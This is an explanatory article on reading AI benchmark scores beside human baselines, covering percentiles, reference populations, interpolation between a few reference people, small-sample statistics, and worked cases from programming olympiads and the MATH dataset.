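# Interpreting AI benchmark scores with scores from only a few people

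## Why an AI's score needs human scores beside it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run AI models through the tasks and publish the results, usually as percentages. Some benchmarks also come with a human baseline, which here means any score from people used for comparison with an AI system's score.

A score of 60% would be a poor result for a model on Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched on the competition platform Kaggle in November 2026. The test has 544 prompts, all simple everyday questions. It is meant to check whether models get such questions right every time, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). A person with no special training would presumably do better than 60%. The same score would be remarkable on Humanity's Last Exam, which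 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) place at the frontier of human knowledge in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A specialist in one discipline is a layperson in most others, so 60% may well be beyond any single person. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the model did worse than a beginner or better than every specialist.

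### Same average, different rank

To interpret a model's score, we need to know how scores vary within a specific group of people. This group, the reference population, is the one we rank the model against, such as all adults, working programmers, or doctoral students in physics. A full distribution is the set of scores from a representative sample of this population. It gives us a score's percentile, which is the share of the reference population that scores below it.

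Here is an invented example. Ten people sit each of two tests, and a model scores 60% on both.

| Test | Scores of the ten people (%) | Average | People below the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 10, 20, 35, 50, 55, 65, 80, 88, 92 | 50 | 6 |
| B | 44, 46, 47, 49, 50, 50, 51, 53, 54, 56 | 50 | 10 |

The small group averages 50% on both tests, so both could carry the line "human performance: 50%". But on test A the model is at the group's 60th percentile, and two people beat it by about 30 points, while on test B it beats everyone. A reader who sees only the average can't tell that the results differ in this way.

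Percentiles also depend on the choice of population. If the ten people on test A are first-year mathematics students and ten professors replace them, the model's percentile will probably fall even though its answers haven't changed. Ten people is also a small sample. Even if the ten on test B were chosen at random from a population in which 26% were better than the model, the sample would include none of that 26% about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

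### The case against a single "human performance" figure

Chapin Lenthall-Cleary and Cole Gaboriault, who study human and machine intelligence as a hobby, complain in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* (LessWrong forum, 2025) that almost all benchmarks give one value for "human performance" or none. They first object that the phrase has no fixed meaning, because people's scores on a task vary wildly with intelligence, knowledge and experience. Benchmark makers do base their human scores on quite different people. For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games, the original baseline was the second-best human player. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a revision that made the baseline less sensitive to outliers.

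Even if the figure were a perfect estimate of the average person's score, the problem with tests A and B would remain. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault imagine a model that scores 20% better than the average person. The average alone doesn't show whether that model is at the 60th percentile or above the geniuses. Publishing the individual scores is part of the remedy and takes almost no extra work, since anyone who has computed an average already has them. A minority of benchmarks publish an expert score next to the general one, which the essay considers somewhat helpful because two scores give at least a rough sense of the scale.

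They also worry about misuse. A benchmark maker who wants a test to look hard for machines can recruit above-average people and call their average "human performance". In public debate, someone can quote a model's score that sounds low even though the model outscored most people, or one that sounds high even though most people did better. They mainly criticise ARC-AGI, whose published human figures they call deceptive, and the time horizons of the evaluation organisation METR, which they like better but fault for not including any distribution.

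The essay speculates that the habit of calling the best person's score "human performance" comes partly from strong definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If AGI means a system that can do anything humans can, and that means matching the best human at every task, then the best person's score becomes the human standard. The phrase then spreads to people who never held the definition. This seems plausible, but it fits poorly with the essay's closing charge that withheld data usually indicates incompetence or deliberate deception. If loose language explains much of the habit, many benchmark makers will have followed it in good faith.

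Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They write that AI researchers tend to test whichever people are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers. Whether a model is said to have reached "human level" then depends on who took the test as well as what was on it.

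One reader of the LessWrong essay doubted that better human data would change many minds. Models quickly saturate each new benchmark, scoring so high that the test can no longer separate them. The reader thought this pattern should already be persuasive, and that people who dismiss it would dismiss percentiles too. The counter-argument in the thread was that developers could produce the same pattern by simply training models on whichever narrow skills were in focus, and that a statement that a model is smarter than some high percentage of people would be harder to ignore. That second claim is a hunch about persuasion, and the measurement problem exists whether or not the hunch is right.

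### Three levels of human data

In place of the single figure, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault rank what benchmark makers could offer, from the best to the barely sufficient:

1. A full distribution that represents the population, together with correlations between the scores and other relevant variables, such as IQ, age, years of experience or level of education.
2. Distributions within selected groups, with an account of how the makers chose the groups and the people in them. For a mathematics benchmark at doctoral level, the essay suggests undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers.
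3. Scores from a few people whose standing one can estimate from other facts (a competitive programmer and a near-beginner, for instance), plus best estimates of the score at a few points in the distribution.

A reference group consists of several people who share a qualification and whose scores appear together. A reference person is an individual whose score comes with information about their skill.

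The last item on the list combines two sorts of judgement, estimated placements and estimated distribution points. For an estimated placement, a reference person takes the test, so the score is measured and only the person's percentile is estimated. For an estimated distribution point, nobody is tested, and someone judges what people at, say, the 95th percentile would score. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault concede that data of this sort relies heavily on the trustworthiness of whoever makes the estimates.

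They also set a minimum for benchmark makers, who must report all the data they collected. If a full distribution is impractical, benchmark makers must at least give scores for two people or groups at different points in the distribution, along with good-faith estimates of where those people or groups stand or information that bears on it, which may include results on other tests. They must also make every effort to test people and models under similar conditions, and describe those conditions openly.

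Two human scores are needed to place a model within a range. Suppose a programmer at about the 50th percentile scores 40% and a model scores 60%. The model did better than that person, but we can conclude little else. If a second programmer, at about the 95th percentile, scores 80%, the model falls between the two, so its own percentile probably lies somewhere between 50 and 95. That range is wide, and it fails if either person had an unusually good or bad day or if their percentiles are wrong, but it rules out the claims that the model is a beginner and that it outclasses the experts.

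Lenthall-Cleary's game Starburst is a fair test of the advice to put human scores beside an AI's. A player works out the physical laws of a fictional universe from observations of its sky. Later technological eras bring better instruments, so solving the game in an earlier era is a better result. Lenthall-Cleary (2026) reports in *Starburst* that Gaboriault solved it in era 6 and another friend in era 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in April 2026 the best model in the price tier he usually tests, solved it in era 10. He equates era 10 with a somewhat smart or "ordinary smart" person, and he suspects that the best human geniuses would solve the game early in era 4.

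Only the results in eras 5 and 6 are measurements of people. The descriptions of eras 4 and 10 are estimated points in a distribution, and the most interesting comparison, between the model and an ordinarily clever person, depends on one of these estimates. The two players whose results Lenthall-Cleary gives were both far ahead of the model, so their scores show that some people beat it but do little to confirm where it stands among the rest. His estimate may well be right, since he knows the game better than anyone.

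It was also hard to test the models and people under similar conditions. For a long time the models received one era at a time, without the irrelevant data, and did not have to decide when to move on. Lenthall-Cleary describes this as arguably unfair in the models' favour. He switched to a format much closer to the human one only when Claude Opus 4.6 could handle it.

### Why full distributions are rare

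The most obvious obstacle to getting human scores is time. The three human tests of Starburst took 12, 14 and 48 hours. Lenthall-Cleary expects a related game about technology to take 50 to 100 hours or more. When he wrote, that game was over a year old and still had no complete human playthrough.

Estimating a distribution of human scores takes far more than three people. If a model scores near the middle of a population, estimating its percentile to within about 3 percentage points takes a random sample of roughly 1,000 people, because the 95% margin of error for a share near one half is about 1 divided by the square root of the sample size. At 12 hours each, testing them would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. At 48 hours each, it would take four times as long. Even then, estimates at the top of the distribution would be imprecise, because only about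 ten of the 1,000 people would score above the population's 99th percentile.

Benchmark makers also can't easily spread the expense over many years. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault note that testing the same person twice on the same task is impractical and often impossible, because the person has already seen it. When models saturate a benchmark and its makers replace it with a harder one, the old human baseline is of little use for the new test, an objection Romero and colleagues raise to baselines tied to a single benchmark.

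Human scores on expert-level tests are hard to collect because few people can answer research questions in a narrow field, and those who can have other work. A benchmark that covers many fields needs specialists in each, and some fields may not have a thousand.

Collecting scores from the general population might reveal very little. On difficult or knowledge-heavy tests, most people score near zero. Imagine that 97 adults out of 100 solve nothing on a graduate-level mathematics benchmark. A model that solves a single problem is at the 97th percentile, and a model that solves half of them may be at the 99th. Both percentiles are correct, but they make two very different models look nearly equal. Scores from mathematics undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers would show the difference between the models and cost much less to collect.

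### The case for a representative sample

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and proposes testing an AI system on several unpublished tasks for each. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The system would be rated in each faculty by the percentage of the sample that it outperforms.

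Burnell and colleagues recommend a sample that is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree in the United States. This is a compromise between covering the full range of human ability and learning how systems will do in real situations, which call on knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. Romero and colleagues use everyone in the world as their reference population, and regard even the large international school assessments PISA and TIMSS as too narrow to represent it. Percentiles from the two schemes would not be interchangeable, because a model that beats half of all people alive would probably beat fewer than half of those who finished secondary school.

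Such a sample supports claims that a few reference people could not. A system that scores above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half the sample in each. A system below the median in even one has, by this standard, a significant weakness. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues caution that any practical sample will probably miss part of what humans can do. They considered a stricter test, a score at or above the sample's maximum, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The chance presence or absence of one extraordinary person can change the maximum a lot.

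All this was still a plan when the paper appeared. The paper's cognitive profiles describe hypothetical systems, and adequate tests were largely missing for half of the faculties. In the accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), attention, executive functions and social cognition.

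The two proposals agree on the ideal but suit different claims. The claim that a system matches most people at reasoning, or that it has reached general intelligence, depends on the share of people it outperforms, and scores from two acquaintances with guessed percentiles are much too weak to support it. The tasks used to test such claims also tend to be ones that any educated adult can attempt. A representative sample is not suitable for specialist work. A random thousand adults will probably include no research mathematicians, so their scores cannot show how a model compares with that group, whereas scores from ten research mathematicians could give a rough answer.

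Some tests will have no human scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, allows for this. Under the standard, developers who have a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers who have none should explain why a human comparison would not be appropriate or feasible, and describe how they obtained the expert judgements or other reference points they used instead.

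## Two programmers on a coding benchmark

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault suggest testing a competitive coder and a near-beginner, a smart person who has taken one coding class. They give no scores for the pair and no method for turning two scores into a model's percentile. The scores and placements in the worked example below are invented.

The person with one coding class solves 20% of the tasks, the competitive coder solves 80%, and a model solves 60%. These scores are measured, but we are guessing when we place the person with one class at the 30th percentile of everyone who programs and the competitive coder at the 98th.

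If the placements are right, the model's percentile is between 30 and 98. A narrower range requires an assumption about how programmers' scores are distributed between those two people's scores.

### Interpolating between the two

The usual assumption is that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most people score near the average and fewer score far from it. The standard deviation measures the curve's width. Each percentile corresponds to a fixed number of standard deviations above or below the average, called a z-score. The 50th percentile has a z-score of 0, the 30th has −0.52 and the 98th has 2.05.

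Under this assumption equal steps in score are equal steps in z-score, so we can draw a straight line between the two people and read off the model's position:

z = z1 + (s − s1)/(s2 − s1) × (z2 − z1)

Here s1 and z1 are the score and z-score of the weaker programmer, s2 and z2 are those of the stronger one, and s is the model's score. The model's 60% is two-thirds of the way from 20% to 80%, so its z-score is −0.52 + 2/3 × 2.57, or about 1.19. This puts it at the 88th percentile, meaning that about 12 programmers in 100 would beat it.

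### When the coder's placement is off

The 98th percentile was a guess. Someone who knows the coder less well, or has a different idea of how good most programmers are, might have said the 90th or the 99.9th. The three scores and the placement of the person with one coding class stay the same in every row below.

| Coder's estimated placement | Model's percentile | Programmers in 100 who would beat the model |
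|---|---|---|
| 90th | 75th | 25 |
| 98th | 88th | 12 |
| 99.9th | 97th | 3 |

The share of programmers ahead of the model differs by a factor of eight between the top and bottom rows because the model's score is closer to the coder's than to the weaker person's. Two-thirds of any change in the coder's z-score carries over to the model's, compared with one-third of any change in the weaker person's. Moving the weaker person down to the 10th percentile puts the model at the 83rd, and moving them up to the 50th puts it at the 91st. A benchmark maker with time to look into only one person's standing should choose the person whose score is closer to the model's.

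Percentiles near the top also make large disagreements look small. The 98th and 99.9th percentiles are a full standard deviation apart, about twice the distance between the 30th and the 50th. A coder's reputation among friends is unlikely to settle which of the two is right. A contest rating would help, but it ranks the coder only among people who enter contests, so someone would still have to estimate how those people compare with other programmers.

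### When the scores don't follow a bell curve

The bell curve that passes through our two programmers has an average of 32% and a standard deviation of 23 points. It puts about 8% of programmers below zero, which is impossible. So the curve is wrong at low scores, and it may be wrong elsewhere too.

On a hard test, scores tend to bunch near the bottom, with a long tail of better results (a positive skew). One simple way to represent this is to assume that the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve. Interpolating between the logarithms of the two programmers' scores then puts the model at the 94th percentile. On an easy test, most programmers do well and a few do much worse. If we assume instead that the logarithms of the share of tasks people *fail* follow a bell curve, the model comes out at the 78th percentile. Both curves fit the two programmers' results exactly, as the ordinary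 bell curve does, so we can't tell from those results which of the three curves is right.

Testing a third person who seems to be a middling programmer would give some evidence about the shape of the distribution. The median programmer would score about 27% under the positive skew, 32% under the ordinary bell curve and 40% under the opposite skew. But one person's score on a short test is noisy, and the first two possibilities are only five or six points apart.

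### Which programmers?

The 88th percentile is a rank among everyone who programs. If one adult in twenty programs and no other adult could beat the model, then 12% of that 5%, or 0.6% of all adults, would beat it, and its percentile among adults would be above 99.

If the reference population is competitive coders instead, our coder might be at the 50th percentile and the person with one class at the 1st. The same formula then puts the model at the 22nd percentile. A developer could truthfully advertise that the model outperforms 99% of adults, and a critic could answer that most competitive coders beat it.

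The two reference people's percentiles also need to be for the same population. It would be easy to take the coder's percentile from a contest website, which ranks only people who enter contests, and guess the other person's percentile among programmers in general. The formula would still return a number, but it wouldn't be a percentile in any population.

### Beyond the better programmer

Suppose a newer model scores 90%, above the competitive coder. If we extend the line, the formula gives a z-score of 2.48, which would leave 6 or 7 programmers in 1,000 ahead of the model. Under the positive skew the figure is 11 or 12 in 1,000, and under the opposite skew it is 4 in 10,000. The highest estimate is nearly thirty times the lowest. For the model at 60%, the same three shapes gave estimates between 6 and 22 programmers in 100, so the highest was less than four times the lowest.

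When a model scores between two people, its percentile must lie between theirs, whatever the shape of the distribution. When it scores above both, the only upper limit is 100. Errors in placing the people also matter more. For the model at 90%, an error in the coder's z-score is multiplied by 7/6, and the factor rises with the model's score. The data does support a lower bound. If the coder really is at the 98th percentile, the newer model is above the 98th. To estimate how far above, the benchmark maker needs a score from a better coder.

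### People drawn at random

The two programmers were useful because we knew something about them. We wouldn't need to know anything about people sampled at random, but we would need many more of them.

Take the simplest result, in which the model beats everyone in the sample. If a share p of the population would beat the model, the chance that none of n randomly chosen people does is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5% is

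p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

and this is the 95% upper bound on the share of people who would beat the model. It is the calculation that gave 26% for ten people in the invented test B. With two people the bound is 78%, so beating two random programmers is compatible with being worse than most programmers. With nine people it is 28%, and with 36 it is 8%. Getting it below 2%, which would place the model above the 98th percentile, takes 149 people, all of whom the model must beat.

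If the model beats one of two random people and loses to the other, as it did with our two programmers, the 95% interval for the share of people who would beat it runs from about 1% to 99%. So nearly all of the information in the 88th percentile estimate came from the placements.

The bound uses only the fact that the model won. A method from neuropsychology also uses the scores. Clinicians often have to compare one patient with a handful of healthy people, and in 1998 Crawford and Howell proposed this test for the purpose:

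t = (x − mean)/(SD × √((n + 1)/n))

Here x is the individual's score, or in our case the model's, and the mean and standard deviation (SD) come from the n people in the sample. The square root makes the denominator slightly larger than the SD, because the sample's mean is only an estimate of the population's. We then look up t in the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve but has fatter tails because the SD is also an estimate.

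Suppose five randomly chosen programmers average 50% with an SD of 15 points, and a model scores 80%. The model is two SDs above the mean, which would put it at the 98th percentile if those figures were exact. Crawford and Howell's test gives t = 30/(15 × √1.2) = 1.83, which with four degrees of freedom corresponds to about the 93rd percentile. This raises the estimated share of programmers who would outscore the model from 2 in 100 to 7 in 100.

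The usual one-sample t-test would be the wrong test here. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains that Crawford and Howell's test is more conservative because it assumes that the single score varies as much as the controls' scores do, whereas the one-sample test treats that score as a constant. In our example, the one-sample test would give t = 4.47. That looks like the 99th percentile, but the test is for whether the average programmer could score as high as 80%.

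The 93rd percentile is a central estimate, and its 95% confidence limits in this example run from about the 65th percentile to above the 99.9th. The University of Aberdeen's *Program* page, which distributes software for the test, points users to a newer version that adds confidence limits, which are very useful with only five people.

Crawford and Howell's test also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Piovesana (2014) compared three ways of converting scores on seven psychological tests with different amounts of skew: the plain z-score, Crawford and Howell's method, and a z-score based on the median. The plain z-score produced the smallest errors, but even its errors were considerable when the positive skew was strong. The samples were of adequate size, so the results are little help in judging whether Crawford and Howell's correction is worth making with five people. They do suggest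 that the correction won't make a percentile accurate on a benchmark where most people score near zero.

### Why these formulas don't fit hand-picked people

Both formulas assume that every member of the population had the same chance of being in the sample, but we chose the competitive coder for their skill and the other programmer for their lack of it.

If we put the two programmers into Crawford and Howell's formula anyway, the mean is 50%, the SD is 42 points and the model lands at the 56th percentile, whereas interpolation put it at the 88th. The results differ because the formula doesn't use what we know about the two people and treats them as ordinary programmers who happened to score 20% and 80%. If we replace the weaker one with another competitive coder who scores 84%, the formula puts the model at about the 5th percentile, even though neither the model nor the population of programmers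 has changed.

The upper bound fails in the same way. If a model beats nine people who have each taken one coding class, it doesn't follow that at most 28% of programmers would beat it, because no strong programmer could have been among the nine. The bound may hold for people with one coding class, if the nine are a random sample of them. Similarly, a benchmark maker who draws nine doctoral students at random from a department can apply the formulas to that department's doctoral students as a reference group. Extending the result to programmers in general again requires estimating where the group places among them.

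### LiveOIBench ranks models among real contestants

Many programming contests publish every contestant's result, which removes much of this guesswork. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 403 problems from 72 contests held between 2023 and 2025 by 14 informatics olympiads, which are programming competitions mostly for school students. Human results were available for 46 of the contests.

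A model's human percentile is the percentage of a contest's participants whom it outscored, averaged over the contests. The model's programs are marked with each contest's official test cases, including partial credit for solving easier versions of a problem. The model gets eight attempts, and the best one counts. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reached 81.76.

This percentile was measured, but against an unusual group of people. About 90 countries each send up to four students to the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), after several rounds of national selection. A contestant in the middle of that field is probably far better at this kind of problem than most professional programmers. The 82nd percentile in LiveOIBench therefore can't be compared with the 88th in our invented example. To work out GPT-5's rank among professional programmers, a reader would have to estimate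 where the contestants rank among those programmers.

The population also changes from contest to contest. The European Junior Olympiad admits only students under 15 and a half, while the Croatian Open Competition is an online series open to anyone. Zou and colleagues looked up contestants' ratings on Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and rates participants. The median was about 2,116 at the 2024 IOI and about 1,422 in the 2023 qualifying round of Russia's Open Olympiad. When they divided the contests into four levels by problem difficulty, GPT-5's percentile was 74 at the hardest level and 97 at the easiest. Harder contests tend to attract stronger students, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from harder problems and how much from stronger competitors. The overall 81.76 is an average of GPT-5's percentiles in many populations, not the percentage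 of any one population that it outscored.

Percentiles can also rank two models differently than raw scores do. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fully solved 47.8% of the problems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 44.5%. But Gemini's average percentile was higher, at 72 versus 60. The share of solved problems ignores partial credit, which counts towards a contestant's total. Also, a few extra points can move a contestant past many people in one contest and almost nobody in another.

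The Codeforces ratings give Zou and colleagues another way to place a model, which is close in spirit to our interpolation but uses many reference people. For each contest they look for the rating r that satisfies

m = Σ 1/(1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

where m is the model's rank and r_i is the rating of contestant i. Each term in the sum is the probability that contestant i would beat someone rated r. A rating that is too low makes the expected rank worse than the model's actual rank, and one that is too high makes it better. GPT-5's rating by this method was 2414. The placements of the reference people come from earlier contests, so nobody has to guess them. The weak point is coverage, because some contestants have no rating or compete under another name. Zou and colleagues therefore left out contests with fewer than 15 usable ratings.

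### Does interpolation give the right answer?

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) publishes its rankings, so we can hide almost all of the results, interpolate between two contestants, and check the answer. We use the 2023 contest, which LiveOIBench includes. CLIST, a site that collects programming contest results, lists one contestant in 85th place with 232.5 points out of 600. The IOI's *Rain Jiang* page lists Jiang in 5th place out of 350 with 447.5 points. These two contestants, at the 76th and 98.6th percentiles, are our reference people.

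Kshitij Sodani scored 387 points, according to the International Olympiad in Informatics' *Kshitij Sodani* page. Interpolation puts that score at an estimated 96.2nd percentile, with about 13 contestants ahead. Sodani actually came 13th, with 12 ahead, at the 96.3rd percentile.

One success could be luck, so we used the medal thresholds for two more checks. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) lists 362 contestants for 2024. A bronze medal required 216.97 points, silver 289.31 and gold 359.71. From the medal counts, we know what share of contestants scored below each threshold. In the table, we use the bronze and gold thresholds as reference points to estimate the percentile of the silver threshold. We did the same calculation for 2025, for which the IOI lists 330 contestants.

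| Contest | Bronze threshold | Gold threshold | Silver threshold, interpolated | Silver threshold, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | 47.8th percentile | 90.6th | 73.9th | 73.5th |
| IOI 2025 | 50.0th percentile | 91.5th | 73.7th | 74.8th |

So the bell curve is a good approximation for the upper half of the IOI field. The IOI is a favourable case because it awards partial credit on six hard problems, which spreads strong contestants out. Scores may be distributed quite differently on a benchmark with all-or-nothing tasks taken by people of very mixed ability.

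These checks also used exact placements, which a benchmark maker usually won't have and may have to estimate from results on other tests. Suppose we had placed Jiang in 2023 by the previous year's result, 36th out of 349, or about the 90th percentile. Interpolation would then have put Sodani at the 87th percentile, with 47 contestants ahead instead of 12. This error is much larger than the one caused by assuming a bell curve, even though the previous year's IOI is about as relevant as another test can be. Jiang's 2021 result, 5th out of 351, would have given almost exactly the right answer. Someone who had seen both results would at least have known that the placement was uncertain.

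Extrapolation was less accurate than the percentiles alone suggest. In 2024 Jiang scored 434.4 points, well above the gold threshold. Extending a line through only the bronze and silver thresholds puts Jiang at the 97.7th percentile, while the actual figure was 98.6. The error is less than one percentile point, but the estimate implies that 8 contestants finished ahead of Jiang when only 4 did.

### Models at the olympiad

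AI systems can be compared with the same reference points. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a model it had specialised for the contest, in the 2024 IOI. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1-ioi scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. That is just below the bronze threshold, at about the 46th percentile. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362.14 points, just above the gold threshold and at about the 91st percentile. No contestant had 10,000 submissions, so only the 46th percentile is a rank under the contest's rules.

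OpenAI later tested its more general model o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 points within the limit of 50 submissions. Interpolating between the gold threshold and Jiang's score puts o3 at about the 96th percentile. However, OpenAI tested o3 after the contest and used a version with newer training data, so it may have had an advantage that the students did not.

Differences in conditions can also work against a model. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with all IOI contestants and with the gold medallists on three olympiad problems. On one, Prisoner Challenge, the model scored 28.60 points above the average contestant and 10.24 below the average gold medallist. If we place those averages at the 50th and 95th percentiles, the model is near the 89th. On the other two problems it scored below the average contestant.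 But GPT-5.5 had a single attempt at each problem and ran at medium reasoning effort, while the contestants had five hours for three problems and could submit up to fifty times for each. The low scores may therefore be due as much to the single attempt as to the model's ability, and three problems are too few to separate the two.

These percentiles are now mostly of historical interest. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, and would have come first. It also reports that an OpenAI system has since beaten every human at a contest held by the Japanese site AtCoder. The perfect ICPC score is an example of a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test is too easy to separate those at the top. The teams' results still show that the system was ahead of the whole field, but testing more people could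 not show how hard a problem it could have solved, or distinguish it from another system that also solved all twelve.

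## MATH: six students and twenty problems

Olympiads test hundreds of contestants, so a benchmark built from their problems comes with human scores. MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics contests, had no such scores, so its makers asked six people to try 20 of the problems. Researchers and journalists were still using two of those six results years later.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, sorted the problems into seven subjects and five difficulty levels. The first problems of the AMC 8, an easy American contest, are often level 1, and problems from the AIME, an exam for students who did well in earlier rounds, are level 5. Each problem has a single short answer that a program can mark. The best model they tested solved 6.9% of the problems.

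Six university students, all in computer science, had one hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. The problems were drawn at random from the 5,000 in the MATH test set.

| Participant | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8/20 (40%) | 22–61% |
| Ambivalent towards mathematics | 13/20 (65%) | 43–82% |
| Likes mathematics | 14/20 (70%) | 48–85% |
| Likes mathematics | 15/20 (75%) | 53–89% |
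| Perfect score on the AMC 10, attended the USAMO several times | 18/20 (90%) | 70–97% |
| Three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 18/20 (90%) | 70–97% |

The AMC 10 is an early round of the American math contest series that ends with the USAMO, the national olympiad. The intervals are not in the paper, and the next part explains them.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that the test was small and said they only wanted a rough sense of human performance. They explained that they could not recruit on crowdsourcing sites because MATH demands a strong mathematical background and a lot of time. Four of the six participants were co-authors of the paper, and the other two were friends or acquaintances. The four co-authors may have recognised some problems from helping to build the dataset, which could have raised their scores.

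### What 20 problems can show

Each problem is worth 5 percentage points, so one lucky guess or careless slip moves a score by 5 points. The choice of problems matters too, because another random 20 might have suited a student better or worse. The intervals in the table show how far a score could be from the share of the whole test set that the student would have solved under the same conditions. They are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions from small samples:

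(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of problems solved, n is the number of problems, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives an interval of about 22% to 61% for a score of 8/20, and about 70% to 97% for 18/20.

These intervals are wide, but they were narrow enough for the comparison Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to make in 2021, because even the bottom of the weakest student's interval was about three times the best model's score. The same data became much less useful once models reached 80% or 90%.

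Narrowing the medallist's interval to about 5 points on either side would take roughly 140 problems, or seven hours at three minutes each. For the student who scored 40%, it would take about 370 problems and more than 18 hours, because the margin of error is larger for scores near 50%.

Comparing the students with each other is easier, because they all had the same problems and any luck in which problems were drawn affected everyone. The medallist solved ten more than the weakest student. Two people of equal ability would differ by this much at most about once in 80 tests, whichever problems each student missed. The gap between the medallist's 18/20 and another student's 15/20 is weaker evidence of a difference in ability. Even if the medallist solved everything the other student did plus three more, a difference at least that lopsided would occur a quarter of the time between two people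 of equal ability.

Giving all six students the same 20 problems doesn't help when we compare a student with a model that took the whole test. If those problems happened to be easier than average, all six scores are too high.

### Two people at 18 out of 20

The two top scorers got the same score, although one had a much stronger contest record. One had attended the USAMO, and the other had won gold at the IMO three times. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* estimates that about 7,000 American students a year qualify for the AIME, or 1 in 600 of their age group, and that six make the IMO team, or 1 in 680,000. USAMO attendees are somewhere between these groups.

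This is partly a ceiling effect. The medallist's two wrong answers both came from small arithmetic errors, so none of the problems involved mathematics that was too hard for this person. More problems of the same kind would mainly have measured how carefully the two of them calculate. Twenty level 5 problems might have separated them, but the student who scored 40% could then have ended up near zero.

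Hendrycks and colleagues say that experts could in theory score 100%, given enough time. This point on the distribution of human scores is an estimate, since nobody took the test without a time limit. It is plausible for people like the medallist, and it means that a model scoring 95% could beat the medallist's recorded score but still score lower than the medallist could with an afternoon to work.

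### Did the time limit make MATH look hard?

Some readers have objected that many MATH problems are routine exercises, and that the students did badly because they had only an hour. Hendrycks and colleagues printed all 20 problems, so we can check the first claim. One problem is to find the number other than 15 whose square is 225. Another is to find the sum of the roots of a cubic equation, which anyone who remembers the rule can read off the coefficients. Most of the 20 take a few lines of working for someone who knows the right technique.

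A few are harder. One asks for the smallest possible value of

√(58 − 42x) + √(149 − 140√(1 − x²))

with x between −1 and 1. The trick is to see each of the two outer square roots as the distance from a point on a circle of radius 7 to a fixed point. The fixed points are at distances 3 and 10 from the centre, in perpendicular directions. The sum is smallest when the point on the circle lies on the straight line between them, so the answer is √(3² + 10²) = √109. A good contestant might see this in a minute, and someone who doesn't see it could spend the whole hour on it.

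So the first part of the objection is largely right, at least for these 20 problems. The second part is harder to judge because we have only the students' totals. The student who scored 8/20 may have run out of time with easy problems left, or may have forgotten the techniques and had time to spare. We would know which if the answers had been marked after an hour and again when the students finished.

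The time limit may have mattered less for the medallist than the ban on calculators. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes an AI developer's rough estimate that top humans need about one minute for a MATH problem. At that pace, the medallist would have finished in 20 minutes and had 40 left to check the arithmetic. But all six students were unpaid volunteers and may have had little reason to check their work.

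Human time limits are also not directly comparable to limits on how much text a model may generate, according to *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics up to research level. The 90% is therefore best read as what two very strong contestants scored in one hour by hand.

### What the six descriptions add

The six scores average 72%. Because Hendrycks and colleagues published the individual scores, readers can also see that a computer science student missed 12 of the 20 problems and that someone without an IMO medal matched a three-time winner.

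The scores also rise in the order the descriptions suggest, from the student who dislikes mathematics to the two with contest records. Scores assigned at random would match the descriptions this well about once in 180 times. Even with only six people, this is some evidence that MATH measures mathematical skill, though the evidence would be weaker if the students described their feelings about mathematics after seeing their results.

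The contest records are the most useful descriptions for placing someone in a population, because we know roughly how many people reach each stage. "Likes mathematics" could describe someone at almost any percentile. The lowest-scoring student, with 8/20, was doing a PhD in computer science and had probably studied far more mathematics than most adults. Most adults would presumably score below 40%, so the students' range of 40% to 90% does not cover the general population.

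Even so, the six scores work as a rough ladder for models:

| Year | Best model's score | Compared with the six students |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6.9% | Behind all six |
| 2022 | 65% | Level with the ambivalent student |
| 2023 | 84.3% | Ahead of four, behind the two with contest records |
| Early 2025 | 97.9% | Ahead of all six |

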